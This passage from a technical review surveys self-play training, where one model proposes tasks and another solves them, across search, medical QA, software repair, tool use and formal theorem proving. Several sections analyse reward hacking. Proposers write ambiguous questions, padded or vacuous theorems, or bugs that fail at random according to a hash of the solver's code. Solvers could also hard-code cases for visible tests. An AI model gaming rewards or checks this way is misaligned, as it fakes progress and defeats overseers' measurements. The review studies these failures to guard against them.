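Dr. Zero therefore came close on average to training on human questions, but how it compared depended on the type of question. The 3B model beat Search-R1 on all three single-fact datasets and lost on all four datasets with questions that require chaining facts. The results also slightly overstate performance because they come from each model's best round. The 7B model peaked in the second round and fell to 36.0 in the third.

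Variety seems to partly explain the lead over R-Zero. Yue and colleagues had a Gemini model classify 500 questions from the adapted R-Zero, and 95.6% had only one hop. Removing the starting document lowered the 3B model's average after one round from 30.4 to 24.5, while a reward that peaks near a 50% solve rate lowered the average by only about one point.

Dr. Zero has no separate document check. Instead, its prompt calls for a source to support every step, and it withholds the difficulty reward when every attempt fails. The researchers acknowledge that some wrong or ambiguous answers remain.

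### Paths through a knowledge graph

In Search Self-play, an answer alone gives the proposer little information for writing a question. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran the method in *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* and found that only 8.3% of its early questions passed the document check.

The proposer receives a path through Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as links between named things, such as Einstein → ETH Zurich → Zurich → Switzerland → Bern. A language model builds the path before training, choosing one link at a time, and the last item becomes the answer. The proposer also receives a few side branches that it can use to make the question harder. The document check remains in place.

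The path also changes the solver's reward, so that the solver can learn something even from a question on which every attempt fails. Wu and colleagues give a wrong answer partial credit for mentioning items on the path in its reasoning:

partial credit = 0.3 × (share of path items mentioned / highest share in the group)

The answer itself doesn't count as a path item. A wrong attempt that mentions two of the four items gets 0.15 if the best attempt mentions all four. A correct answer earns 1, whatever route the solver took. A solver gets the partial credit for mentioning names, even without understanding them, so it could collect some by listing likely places. Wu and colleagues found only a modest link between mentioning path items and answering correctly.

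| Model | Search Self-play, original report | Search Self-play, rerun | With knowledge-graph paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 48.7 | 44.9 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 49.5 | 47.1 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.3 | 44.5 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 56.3 | 54.9 | 56.1 |
| Search-R1, 7B | 55.7 | 54.4 | 55.2 |

The new method beat the rerun of Search Self-play in all nine configurations that Wu and colleagues tried. However, its scores are about the same as those in the original Search Self-play report, and the rerun's are lower. The two papers used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but the advantage may be partly due to a weak rerun. The advantage doesn't seem to come from easier answers, because Search Self-play's average fell slightly when it used the answers from the graph without the paths.

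### A question that is hard only because it is ambiguous

Search Self-play's proposer could exploit the game by writing a question that is ambiguous without its source documents. The paper gives the example "Who is the earliest-born individual?" Suppose the proposer has read five biographies and its target answer is the person born first, in 1713. A model given the five biographies only has to compare five dates, but a solver searching all of Wikipedia can't tell which individuals the question means.

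| Check or reward | What happens to the question |
|---|---|
| Rules on length, searching and leaked answers | It probably passes |
| Answering from the five biographies | It passes |
| Answering from the biographies plus four unrelated documents | It fails if one of them mentions someone born before 1713 |
| Search Self-play's reward after five failures | It earns 1, the maximum |
| Dr. Zero's difficulty reward after five failures | It earns 0 |

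Search Self-play guards against such questions by adding unrelated documents, taken from searches for other questions, to the document check. If each of the four unrelated documents has a 30% chance of mentioning someone born before 1713, at least one will do so 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). If the chance is 5%, at least one will do so only 19% of the time.

Scores were best with four unrelated documents, but the evidence that such documents help is weak. On questions with chains of facts, the score was 38.2 with no unrelated documents, 36.9 with one, 41.6 with four and 35.9 with seven, which looks more like noise than a trend.

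Random documents are also unlikely to expose a narrower ambiguity. In another published example, the proposer's question was which politician had established a trading store that turned a small Alberta community into a centre of the fur trade. The intended answer was George Smith. The solver's first two searches returned other Alberta politicians, including one who had helped set up a general store in a new village, and it found Smith on the third. A random document would almost never mention a second Alberta politician linked to a store, so documents chosen for their similarity to the question would be a stricter test for ambiguity.

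Dr. Zero's reward rules out questions that the solver never gets right, but not mildly ambiguous ones. If a question has three equally plausible answers and the solver picks one at random, it matches the proposer's answer a third of the time, which is almost exactly the solve rate with the highest expected reward. The solver then learns to favour the proposer's answer, although nothing in the question supports it over the other two.

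A knowledge-graph path gives the proposer a definite chain of facts to ask about, rather than a comparison of whatever it happened to read. The question may still have more than one answer, because a person can have several children or employers, so the document check remains necessary.

### SPICE on medical case reports

Unambiguous questions can still teach a model little. *CasePlay* (2026) examined this problem by applying SPICE to 4,281 published medical case reports. The proposer read a report and wrote a multiple-choice question that the solver had to answer without the report.

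SPICE's proposer kept asking about the same facts. The researchers had a language model split each report into separate clues, about 48 on average, and record which ones the questions used. SPICE's coverage levelled off at 33%, or about 16 clues per report.

The difficulty reward was also high for some poor questions. It is highest for questions that the solver gets right half the time. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2, a larger language model, grade SPICE questions with this solve rate on how many clues they required, how much reasoning they needed, and how plausible the wrong options were. On a scale from 0 to 1, 31.3% scored 0.6 or less. A solver can get a multiple-choice question right half the time by ruling out all but two options and guessing.

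To test whether quality mattered, the researchers trained the same model on two sets of these questions. A random set raised its average benchmark score from 63.1 to 63.5, and a set of only the higher-graded questions raised it to 64.3. The 0.8-point difference between the sets is small, and the paper gives no error bars for it.

In the remedy, also called CasePlay, a model extracts up to four "knowledge points" from each report before training, such as a symptom that returned when doctors reduced the dose of a drug. The proposer still sees the whole report but has to write each question about one assigned point, and the system rotates through the points. This raised coverage to 42%. Without assigned points, 64.5% of the questions were about the diagnosis.

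The second part adds question quality to the proposer's reward. The solver grades each question on the same three criteria, given the answer and the proposer's reasoning. The system compares each grade with those of other questions from the same report, gives it a weight of 0.2, and adds it to the difficulty signal, which uses the same formula as R-Zero.

| Model | Before self-play | R-Zero | SPICE | DARC | CasePlay |
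|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B | 63.1 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 65.0 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 54.4 | 55.3 | 57.2 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| OctoThinker, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 42.1 |

These are averages over seven medical and scientific benchmarks. SPICE beat R-Zero, which uses no documents, on all three models, and CasePlay beat SPICE by 1.0 to 2.5 points. On the 8B model, removing the assigned points lowered CasePlay's score to 64.9, removing the quality grades to 64.3, and freezing the proposer to 63.2.

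The scores before self-play reflect supervised training on examples that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote from a fifth of the reports. That training raised the 8B model's score from 41.0 to 63.1, a gain about seven times as large as the one from self-play.

The average of the solver's quality grades had a correlation of 0.705 with DeepSeek-V3.2's grades, and agreement was weakest on the answer options, at 0.627. The proposer trains to raise these grades, so it could learn to write questions that the solver grades too highly. *CasePlay* reports that quality scores rise during training, but the solver gives those scores too, so they can't rule this out.

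## Software agents that plant bugs and repair them

Large software projects usually have automated tests, each of which runs part of the code and compares the result with the one the programmers expected. A model can therefore turn a working project into a training task by breaking some of its code, and the tests can score the repair. At least one repair always exists, because the original code passed the tests.

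*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, from researchers at Meta and two American universities, applies this idea to real projects. In their system, Self-play SWE-RL, one language model plants bugs as the proposer and repairs them as the solver. It starts with a Docker image, a packaged copy of a project and the software it needs to run. The model isn't given bug reports, a command for running the tests or even the name of the programming language, so it has to find out how the project works by using a command line and an editor.

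### Planting a bug in a shop

The proposer submits one patch (a list of edits) that introduces the bug and another that weakens the tests that would catch it. The proposer also submits a list of the relevant test files, a script that runs them, and a short program that converts the script's output into a list of passed and failed tests.

As a toy example, suppose an online shop has this function in `pricing.py`:

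```python
def discounted(price, percent):
    percent = min(percent, 100)
    return price * (100 - percent) / 100
```

A second file, `basket.py`, adds up the prices in a basket and skips items that are out of stock. The proposer deletes the line that caps discounts at 100% and the code that skips out-of-stock items. A 150% voucher now cuts a price of 50 to −25, so a test that expects 0 fails. A test of a basket with an out-of-stock item also fails. The proposer then weakens both tests so that they check only whether the functions return a number.

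The system runs the code to check the submission:

| Requirement | In the shop |
|---|---|
| The listed test files exist in the original project and include all the weakened ones | Both test files were already there |
| Enough tests pass on the original code | All the shop's tests pass |
| The bug changes a minimum number of code files | It changes two |
| Enough of the passing tests now fail | Two fail |
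| Weakening the tests makes some of the failures disappear | Both disappear |
| Every changed file contributes to the bug | Restoring either file alone fixes one test |

If the proposer had also edited a help message that no test covers, the submission would fail the last check, because restoring that file wouldn't fix anything.

### Scoring the repair and the bug

The solver starts from the broken code with the weakened tests. The system first deletes the project's version history so that the solver can't look up the original code. The solver's prompt contains the weakening patch in reverse, presented as a test improvement that the code doesn't yet pass. In the shop example, the solver would see that a 150% voucher should give a price of 0.

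After each attempt, the system restores the original test files and runs them, so the solver gains nothing by editing the tests. An attempt earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The solver usually makes eight attempts, and the proposer's reward depends on the solve rate:

reward = −1 if the submission fails a check, −0.8 if p-hat is 0 or 1, and 1 − 1.8 × p-hat otherwise

If two of the eight attempts repair the shop, the proposer earns 1 − 1.8 × 0.25, or 0.55.

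For valid tasks, this is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8 and lowered by 0.8, so the best true solve rate is again about 26%. The change makes it less risky to propose hard bugs. A trivial bug now earns −0.8, only slightly more than an invalid one, while a valid bug with the best solve rate earns 0.37 on average. Attempting the harder bug therefore has a higher expected reward than proposing a trivial bug that is sure to be valid, as long as the attempt is valid at least 15% of the time, compared with 61% in Absolute Zero.

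The system also reuses failed repairs. If an attempt restores the discount cap but breaks ordinary discounts, the faulty code becomes the starting point for a new task. The researchers call bugs made this way higher-order bugs and consider them closer to the mistakes that programmers make. They stop at the second order because further rounds would be more likely to duplicate existing bugs.

The solver sees all the tests used to score it, so it could add a special case for a 150% voucher on a price of 50 without fixing the general bug. The researchers didn't observe this, but they recommend keeping some tests hidden in future.

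### One-line bugs, deleted code and coin tosses

When the prompt only asked for bugs, the proposer defaulted to superficial one-line edits, such as changing a variable's starting value from 0 to 1. The researchers therefore told it to delete whole files or large blocks of code while keeping the project able to run. This gave better results because the solver had to work out what the missing code did.

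Deleting large amounts of code also has drawbacks. Real bugs rarely consist of missing code, the solver practises only one kind of edit, and a large deletion may be too hard to repair at first. In the best-performing version, a random half of the prompts instructed the proposer to search the project's version history and undo past fixes or improvements instead.

An appendix describes how a sufficiently capable proposer could defeat the game. It could insert code that fails at random and make the whole project unreadable, so that the solver can't find the fault. Like the hidden coin toss, the bug would keep its ideal solve rate however much the solver trained. Checking that repeated runs agree would not help if the failure depended on a hash of the solver's code, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Each attempt would pass or fail consistently, but the result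 would vary between attempts.

A less devious proposer could hide one type of bug under more and more obfuscation. The researchers respond by using many real projects and limiting self-play, so that the proposer stays close to its original instructions. They therefore don't expect this game to keep improving with more training the way self-play in chess or Go can.

### Gains on real bug reports

The main experiments used Code World Model, a Meta model with 32 billion parameters, in a version from before its own reinforcement learning stage. Training ran for 150 steps on 512 GPUs. On bug reports from real projects, the model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified (500 reports) and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro (731 reports). It stayed ahead of a model trained on the same projects with human-written problem descriptions and tests, although self-play used no such descriptions. The researchers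 estimated the standard error on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 points.

Absolute scores on SWE-bench Verified need particular caution. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Because these faults affect both models, comparing them is safer than relying on either score alone.

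The evidence that proposer training helps is weak. Replacing the difficulty reward with a simple reward for passing the checks made almost no difference. Training only on repairs gave worse results than self-play, but that version used a fixed set of bugs from earlier runs, so it removed both proposer training and the supply of new bugs. A version in which the model kept writing new bugs but learned only from repairing them would separate the two effects.

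An attempt to make the tasks more natural also failed. When the model wrote bug reports in ordinary language, it copied the tests, and the reports made little sense and became nearly identical to one another.

### Bugs that don't resemble real ones

A bug can make a test fail and still be unlike any bug a person would introduce. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with single Python functions in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*. Their proposer could edit a correct function in any way and earned a reward if the edited function still ran, failed a test, and had a solve rate in a middle range.

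The solver's test set had 127 programming tasks, each with four faulty versions. People wrote one version by editing a correct solution and another by editing a model's wrong solution. The other two were unedited wrong solutions from two language models. During ordinary self-play, the solver's repair rates on these bugs rose and then fell, most clearly on the bugs people wrote or edited, while its repair rate on the proposer's bugs kept improving.

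Their remedy uses a reference set of 900 bugs from the same four sources. The proposer receives a higher reward for edits that resemble these bugs, as scored by a code-similarity model, and the solver also trains on the reference bugs.

| Training | Human bugs | Human-edited model bugs | Qwen 7B bugs | gpt-oss-20b bugs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
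| Self-play with reference bugs | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

The untrained model averaged 25.8. Most of the extra gain was on the language models' mistakes, and on human bugs it was about two more repairs out of 127. Since the reference bugs came from the same sources as the test bugs, the result doesn't show how well the method would work on bugs from other sources.

Training the proposer contributed little by itself. A solver that practised against a frozen proposer averaged 27.9, only 1.2 points below ordinary self-play, although that solver had the advantage of some reference bugs.

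### A teacher for bugs that the solver never repairs

In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the solver could learn nothing from most planted bugs. They analysed 63 bugs from projects in four programming languages, with four repair attempts on each. All four attempts failed on 47 bugs and all four succeeded on 3, so GRPO could learn only from the other 13, which had mixed results.

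To find out whether the 47 bugs were impossible to repair or merely too hard, the researchers gave them to a stronger model, the teacher. It repaired 17 at least once in four attempts. The other 30 could still be repairable, but the teacher's attempts provide no evidence that they are.

The teacher acts much like the reference agent in PAIRED, although it never trains. If the solver always fails on a bug that the teacher repairs at least half the time, the solver learns by imitating the teacher's successful repairs. The solver then tries again, and bugs that it now repairs sometimes, but less often than the teacher, are used for reinforcement learning. The proposer earns a reward of 1 for each bug that enters either type of training and nothing for other valid bugs. Tests check that the planted bug breaks what it should and leaves the rest working.

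| Method | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 11.0 |
| Self-play SWE-RL, reimplemented | 29.1 | 13.1 |
| The same with teacher demonstrations | 29.9 | 14.7 |
| Imitating the teacher on about 6,500 other bugs | 30.8 | 9.8 |
| SWE-growth | 31.7 | 17.2 |

SWE-growth's lead over plain imitation on SWE-bench Pro is small, given that scores vary by about a point between evaluation runs. Its lead is clearer on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks not used in training. SWE-growth differs from self-play plus demonstrations in both the choice of training tasks and the proposer's reward, so comparing them doesn't show how much the proposer's training adds.

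A reimplementation of Self-play SWE-RL gained 1.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 7.8 in the original, and 0.5 of those 1.4 points came from first imitating a larger model. The reimplementation used a different base model and training set-up, so its smaller gain is weak evidence against the original result.

### BenchEvolver: change the solution, then write the problem

Planting bugs requires working software. *BenchEvolver* (2026) instead starts from a competitive programming problem that a model already solves and makes a harder one. It changes the solution first, then writes a problem statement and tests that match it.

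Suppose the original problem gives a list of numbers and asks for the sums of many stretches of it. A table of running totals gives each sum immediately. A harder version lets the numbers change between questions. Updating the table then takes too long, so the solution needs a tree of partial sums instead. Running this new solution produces the expected answers.

A correct program can still come with a misleading problem statement. BenchEvolver therefore has a model write a slow, simple solver from the statement alone and separately work out the answers to the public examples. If either result disagrees with the evolved solution, the system tries to repair the problem and rejects it after three failed repairs. The new problem must also lower the success rate of the target models. With GPT-5.4-mini as the proposer, a separate model judged 97.7% of the accepted problems valid, compared with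 79.3% when the proposer wrote the statement first. The checks can miss an error that one model repeats in all its roles.

For a training experiment, gpt-oss-20b evolved 586 problems from 404 that it had solved in all five attempts. The evolved problems had to be harder for it without becoming impossible. The researchers then trained the same model on three sets of problems:

| Training problems | LiveCodeBench v6, hard | LiveCodeBench-Pro, easy |
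|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 64.6 |
| 880 original | 45.1 | 70.8 |
| 586 evolved | 47.6 | 71.8 |
| Both sets | 48.7 | 72.9 |

These scores are the highest reached during training, selected using the test problems themselves and averaged over two runs. The two tests have only 80 and 96 problems, so adding evolved problems led to about two or three more correct answers.

BenchEvolver never trains a proposer to write problems, and the loop ran only once, so the experiment provides no evidence about training one. The proposer does see a record of earlier successes and failures. GPT-5.4-mini produced an accepted problem from 45 of 65 starting problems with this record and from 37 without it.

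### Tool-R0: inventing both the tools and the request

The tasks in *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) require a model to call software tools, such as a booking service. The proposer invents a user's request, a menu of tools and the correct call. For "Book a table for 4 at Luigi's", the menu might include `book_table`, and the correct call would pass it the restaurant's name and the number 4.

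A program checks that the tool is available, that the call includes all the required information, and that each value appears in the request. The last check can be too strict. If the request said "four" and the call contained 4, the proposer would lose part of its reward, so it has an incentive to write requests whose details the solver can copy verbatim.

None of these checks shows that the call is the best response to the request. If `reserve_seats` were also available, either tool might be right. The solver rates how well the request and call fit together, and a later filter keeps tasks on which the solver's answers consistently match the proposer's. Both safeguards depend on the model's own judgement, as in R-Zero.

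The difficulty reward is highest when the solver succeeds in two to six of eight attempts, and it falls gradually outside that range. A task the solver gets right only once earns 0.58, but one it never gets right earns 0. Without explicit instructions about the subject and the number of tools, the proposer kept writing similar tasks.

The paper reports that self-play training raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on five tool-use benchmarks from 24.9 to 47.8, but the five scores in its results table average 47.3. The best of four versions trained on existing datasets scored 46.1, so self-play's lead is small, and the paper gives no error bars.

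Proposer training helped more here than in the software experiments. Freezing the proposer lowered the average by 6.2 points, about a quarter of the total gain, and removing only the difficulty reward lowered it by 4.3. Training one set of weights for both roles lowered it by 17.4 points. Acikgoz and colleagues attribute this to conflict between the two kinds of training, though Self-play SWE-RL also shared weights between roles and still improved. The difference might come from model size, since Acikgoz and colleagues used a model about 20 times smaller.

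The smaller models usually peaked around the third round and then levelled off or declined slightly. They sometimes produced tasks that passed every check but were poor training material. The 3-billion-parameter model was still improving after five rounds, although it had gained only 4.5 points in the main three-round experiment.

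## Conjectures and proofs checked by a proof assistant

The tests that score repairs in Self-play SWE-RL cover only some inputs, so a solver could pass them with code written just for those inputs. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, checks a proof that a statement holds in every case. A person or a model writes the statement and its proof in a formal language, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the stated hypotheses or earlier results.

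Barring software bugs, an accepted proof guarantees that the statement is true as written, but not that it is interesting or means what its writer intended. A failed search for a proof doesn't show that a statement is false, because a longer search might have succeeded.

Papers on theorem proving usually call the proposer the conjecturer and the solver the prover.

### Minimo: starting from the axioms

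Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, built Minimo, which learned without any human-written mathematics except a short list of axioms. They tested it on propositional logic (the rules for "and", "or" and "not"), arithmetic and group theory. One neural network with about 8.45 million weights, initially random, both proposed and solved the problems.

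A randomly initialized network writes gibberish, so Minimo limited it to well-formed statements. At each step, a program worked out which symbols could still lead to one, and the network chose among those. The statements could still be false, such as 2 + 1 = 0.

Minimo then searched for a proof of each conjecture in a small proof environment called Peano. If it found one, it measured difficulty by the probability the network assigned to that proof, with a lower probability meaning a harder statement. A three-step proof whose steps had probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 would have a probability of 0.01. Minimo labelled the 10% of statements with the least likely proofs "hard", the 50% with the most likely proofs "trivial" and the rest "easy". The network trained on the labelled statements so that it could write new ones at a requested difficulty. The labels are relative, so a tenth of the proved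 statements are labelled "hard" even if all of them are simple to prove.

At first Minimo proved only 10% to 20% of its conjectures. It also learned from the failures, using a method called hindsight relabelling. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 can't succeed, but it may derive 2 + 1 = 3 along the way. Minimo treated that result as if it had been the goal, removed the irrelevant steps and trained on the proof. It skipped facts it had already collected, such as 0 = 0. One failed search could yield hundreds of new true statements, which trained the proposer as well as the solver.

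Poesia and colleagues ran five rounds of 200 conjectures each. The conjectures became harder, and the average proof length in group theory grew from 2.67 steps to 5. Without relabelling, the proposer reverted to easy conjectures. In that case, Minimo proved a much larger share of its arithmetic conjectures, but only because the proposer was adding unnecessary assumptions to trivial conclusions, most often 0 = 0.

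Minimo also got better at proving theorems written by people. Only the final arithmetic agent proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction. The tests were small, though. The arithmetic set had ten problems, including a proof that xy + z equals itself.

The agent couldn't reuse a proved theorem as a step in later proofs, so it mostly made conjectures harder by making them longer. In group theory, where e is the element that changes nothing when multiplied, the conjecture with the longest proof in the last round was

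if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))

Without the multiplications by e, the conclusion is the same as the assumption. The proof took nine steps.

### STP: conjectures that the solver can barely prove

The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) of Dong and Ma (2025) uses one model both to propose conjectures and to prove them. Training started from models that had already learned mathematics. For Lean, this was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which DeepSeek had trained to write proofs, and for Isabelle it was Llemma-7b, a general mathematics model.

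The proposer receives a theorem that the solver has already proved, its proof, and a lemma (a smaller result) used in that proof. For example, given the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, it conjectured that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1.

The solver makes 32 attempts at each conjecture. It makes the same number at each unproved statement in LeanWorkbook, a set of about 89,000 statements translated from ordinary mathematical language. The proposer then trains on conjectures that meet two conditions:

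- The solver proved the conjecture in at least one attempt but no more than a quarter of them, so between one and eight times out of 32.
- A correct proof uses the supplied lemma.

Unlike Minimo, STP lets the model write ill-formed conjectures, but these have no valid proof and so fail the first condition. The proposer gains nothing from a conjecture that the solver can't prove, so *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes the two roles as cooperative rather than zero-sum.

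The first condition implicitly sets a target difficulty. If the true solve rate is p, the chance of one to eight successes in 32 attempts is the sum, for k from 1 to 8, of C(32, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(32 − k).

| True solve rate | Chance of meeting the first condition |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 28% |
| 12% | 97% |
| 25% | 59% |
| 50% | 0.4% |

The chance is highest at a solve rate of about 12%, a harder target than the 26% favoured by Absolute Zero's reward.

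In early experiments with STP, the conjectures drifted towards algebraic manipulation even when the starting theorems were about number theory. Dong and Ma therefore limit how often one lemma can appear in the prompts. They also give more training weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved statements in the dataset. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) nevertheless lists a narrow range of topics among STP's remaining problems.

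### What STP proved

The main baseline was expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly writes proofs and trains on the correct ones, without inventing new statements. Over 48 rounds in Lean, STP generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs, and proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. The previous best result, from another group's expert iteration, was 13.2%. Dong and Ma's own run of expert iteration also scored well below STP.

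The conjectures seem to have helped by giving the solver statements it could prove and learn from. At one point in the Isabelle experiment, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved dataset statements succeeded, while the solver proved at least 47% of the conjectures. Dong and Ma also examined 20 unproved dataset statements by hand and found 13 unprovable, for instance because an assumption was missing. They estimate that even a perfect prover could prove only 39% to 69% of the dataset.

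STP also did better on two separate tests, miniF2F (high-school problems) and ProofNet (college-level problems). The table gives the percentage of problems proved within 3,200 attempts per problem.

| Model | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.3 | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on the same model | 54.9 | 22.0 |
| STP, trained on LeanWorkbook | 61.1 | 23.1 |
| STP, with two validation sets added | 65.0 | 23.9 |

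The gain on ProofNet is small. Dong and Ma also retrained the final model without the proofs of its own conjectures. With 128 attempts per problem, the score fell from 61.2 to 58.3 on miniF2F and from 19.5 to 17.4 on ProofNet. These drops understate what the conjectures contributed, because the conjectures had also helped the solver find the dataset proofs that remained in the training data.

Newer systems have overtaken these scores. *Tool-Assisted Multi-Turn Theorem Proving with LLMs* reports that Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover exceed 80% on miniF2F with only 32 attempts. A model card on AlphaNeural gives OProver-32B 93.3% on miniF2F and 11.3% on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, also with 32 attempts. STP solved 8 of 644 PutnamBench problems, or 1.2%, with 3,200 attempts. OProver revises its proofs using Lean's error messages, so its attempts aren't directly comparable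 with STP's.

### Padded theorems and theorems about nothing

Here are two correct but useless theorems in Lean:

```lean
theorem padded (x y : ℝ) (h : y ^ 3 > 7) : 0 ≤ x ^ 2 :=
  sq_nonneg x

theorem vacuous (x : ℝ) (h₁ : x > 2) (h₂ : x < 1) : x ^ 2 = 17 := by
  exfalso
  linarith
```

The first theorem is the familiar fact that a square is never negative, with an irrelevant hypothesis about y. Lean accepts the proof because a proof doesn't have to use every hypothesis. The second theorem assumes a number that is both greater than 2 and less than 1. No such number exists, so the theorem is vacuous, meaning it is true because it applies to nothing. The proof derives a contradiction from the hypotheses, and anything follows from a contradiction, so the same proof would work with 18 in place of 17.

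Both examples are too easy to pass STP's test of difficulty, but harder versions could pass. For example, if the solver proves a theorem 12% of the time, adding the hypothesis about y leaves the solve rate at about 12%. Similarly, a program in Absolute Zero that only calls an older program can be hard because the older program is hard.

A contradiction can also be less obvious. Suppose a conjecture assumes that a² + b² < 2ab and concludes that a⁷ = b. The assumption is impossible because it is equivalent to (a − b)² < 0. Attempts to derive the conclusion directly fail, but an attempt that finds the contradiction can finish the proof in one line. If 4 of 32 attempts find it, the conjecture meets STP's first condition. It also meets the second if the supplied lemma was that squares are never negative, because the proof uses that lemma.

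STP has another filter, which Dong and Ma call the elegancy filter:

score = length of the shortest correct proof / length of the conjecture

STP discards the lowest-scoring 20% of the remaining conjectures. If a statement and its proof are both 60 characters long, the score is 1, and adding 180 characters of padding to the statement lowers it to 0.25. The filter tends to remove long statements with short proofs, but a short irrelevant hypothesis hardly changes the score. If the proposer pads every statement, the filter still removes only a fifth of them. For Isabelle, STP also rejects conjectures equivalent to the theorem in the prompt.

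Some conjectures still contain unnecessary conditions. One of the three that Dong and Ma chose to illustrate quality gives the sum of the series a + a/4 + a/16 + ... for a between 0 and 1, but the formula holds for every real a. The restriction does little harm here, since the conjecture still sensibly generalises the theorem it came from, which covered a single value of a.

The proof assistant could help detect both faults. To test for padding, the system could delete a hypothesis and check whether the old proof still works. To test for contradictory hypotheses, it could have the solver try to derive a contradiction from them alone. Finding one would prove the hypotheses contradictory, but failing to find one wouldn't show that they are consistent.

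### A guide against long, messy statements

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer on solve rates alone and found that it padded its conjectures more as training went on. Late in the run, over 80% of the conjectures ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems, and the conclusions were nearly ten times as long. A statement such as "A or B or C" is true if any one part is, so a proposer can pad an easy fact with false alternatives, and the solver then has to find the true one.

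Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a third role, the Guide. The proposer receives a problem that the solver hasn't solved and writes a simpler, related one. The Guide scores the new problem for relevance, a simple conclusion and the absence of redundant premises. The proposer's reward is

reward = difficulty reward × Guide's score

The difficulty reward is 1 − p-hat, or 0 if every attempt failed or the problem was among the easiest 30% of the batch. All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The Guide needed brief training on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini to follow the answer format reliably, and then stayed fixed. Its scoring rules explicitly penalize padding but not contradictory premises, although a vacuous conjecture might score poorly for relevance.

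Bailey and colleagues measured how many of 3,323 Lean problems each method had solved at any point in training, then fitted a curve to estimate the share it would eventually solve. The estimate for SGS was 67.1%, about 7 points above the best reinforcement learning baseline. Without the Guide it was 65.5%, a small difference given that the estimates varied by about 1.1 points.

Giving the proposer an unsolved problem to work towards seems to have mattered more. Without a target problem or the Guide, self-play did no better than the baseline, although the proposer wrote many problems that the solver could learn to solve. A frozen proposer beat the baseline but did worse than a trained one, because the solver soon mastered its problems.

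SGS solved more of the 3,323 problems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover did in four attempts per problem. But by then the smaller model had used 6.3 million generations, about 1,900 per problem, and had trained on those same problems. The result shows that a small model can make progress on a fixed set of hard problems, but it doesn't show that the model is a better general prover. SGS also overtook STP after about a million generations.

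### Programs that come with proofs

Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, applied self-play to Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs written in Rust. The proposer writes a specification, which states what inputs a function accepts and what must be true of its output. The solver writes the function and enough of a proof for Verus to confirm that the function always meets the specification.

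Verus sometimes rejects correct programs because it can't complete the proof, and no general program verifier can avoid this entirely. Wilf and colleagues train the solver only on accepted programs, because penalising rejected ones could teach it to avoid correct answers.

The proposer is never trained. Its prompt contains a target difficulty and earlier specifications, each labeled by the share of the solver's ten attempts that succeeded: easy (at least 80%), medium (20% to 80%), hard (under 20%) or impossible (none). The target controlled difficulty only loosely, with average solve rates of 55% for specifications meant to be easy and 36% for those meant to be hard.

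The solver was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Coder model. Starting from 274 specifications, it improved on two sets of problems that it hadn't trained on:

| Method | MBPP, 78 problems | HumanEval, 85 problems |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus, prompting only | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Expert iteration on the 274 specifications | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Self-play | 25.3 | 16.2 |

These are success rates for a single attempt. The paper's headline gain of "up to 9.6x" comes from a different test, in which the model trained on the MBPP specifications themselves and the baseline scored only 3.8%.

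Checking the solutions mattered most. When the solver trained on all its programs, right or wrong, its score, averaged over three benchmarks and several numbers of attempts, fell from 43.3 to 27.9. Removing the difficulty labels lowered it only to 40.9, and using the same example specifications in every prompt lowered it to 38.7.

Specifications can be degenerate in the same ways as theorems. If a function accepts only numbers that are both greater than 2 and less than 1, Verus will accept almost any code for it. If the output must satisfy both conditions instead, no working program can meet the specification. Wilf and colleagues check each specification by attaching it to a placeholder function that Verus accepts without proof. They call this a test of logical consistency, but it mainly catches syntax and type errors, because Verus never has to show that any real function could meet the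 specification.

A consistent specification can still be too weak. In their introductory example, Wilf and colleagues describe a sorting function that must leave its list in order. A function that deletes every element also meets that requirement, because an empty list is always in order.

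## Self-set tasks where no answer can be checked

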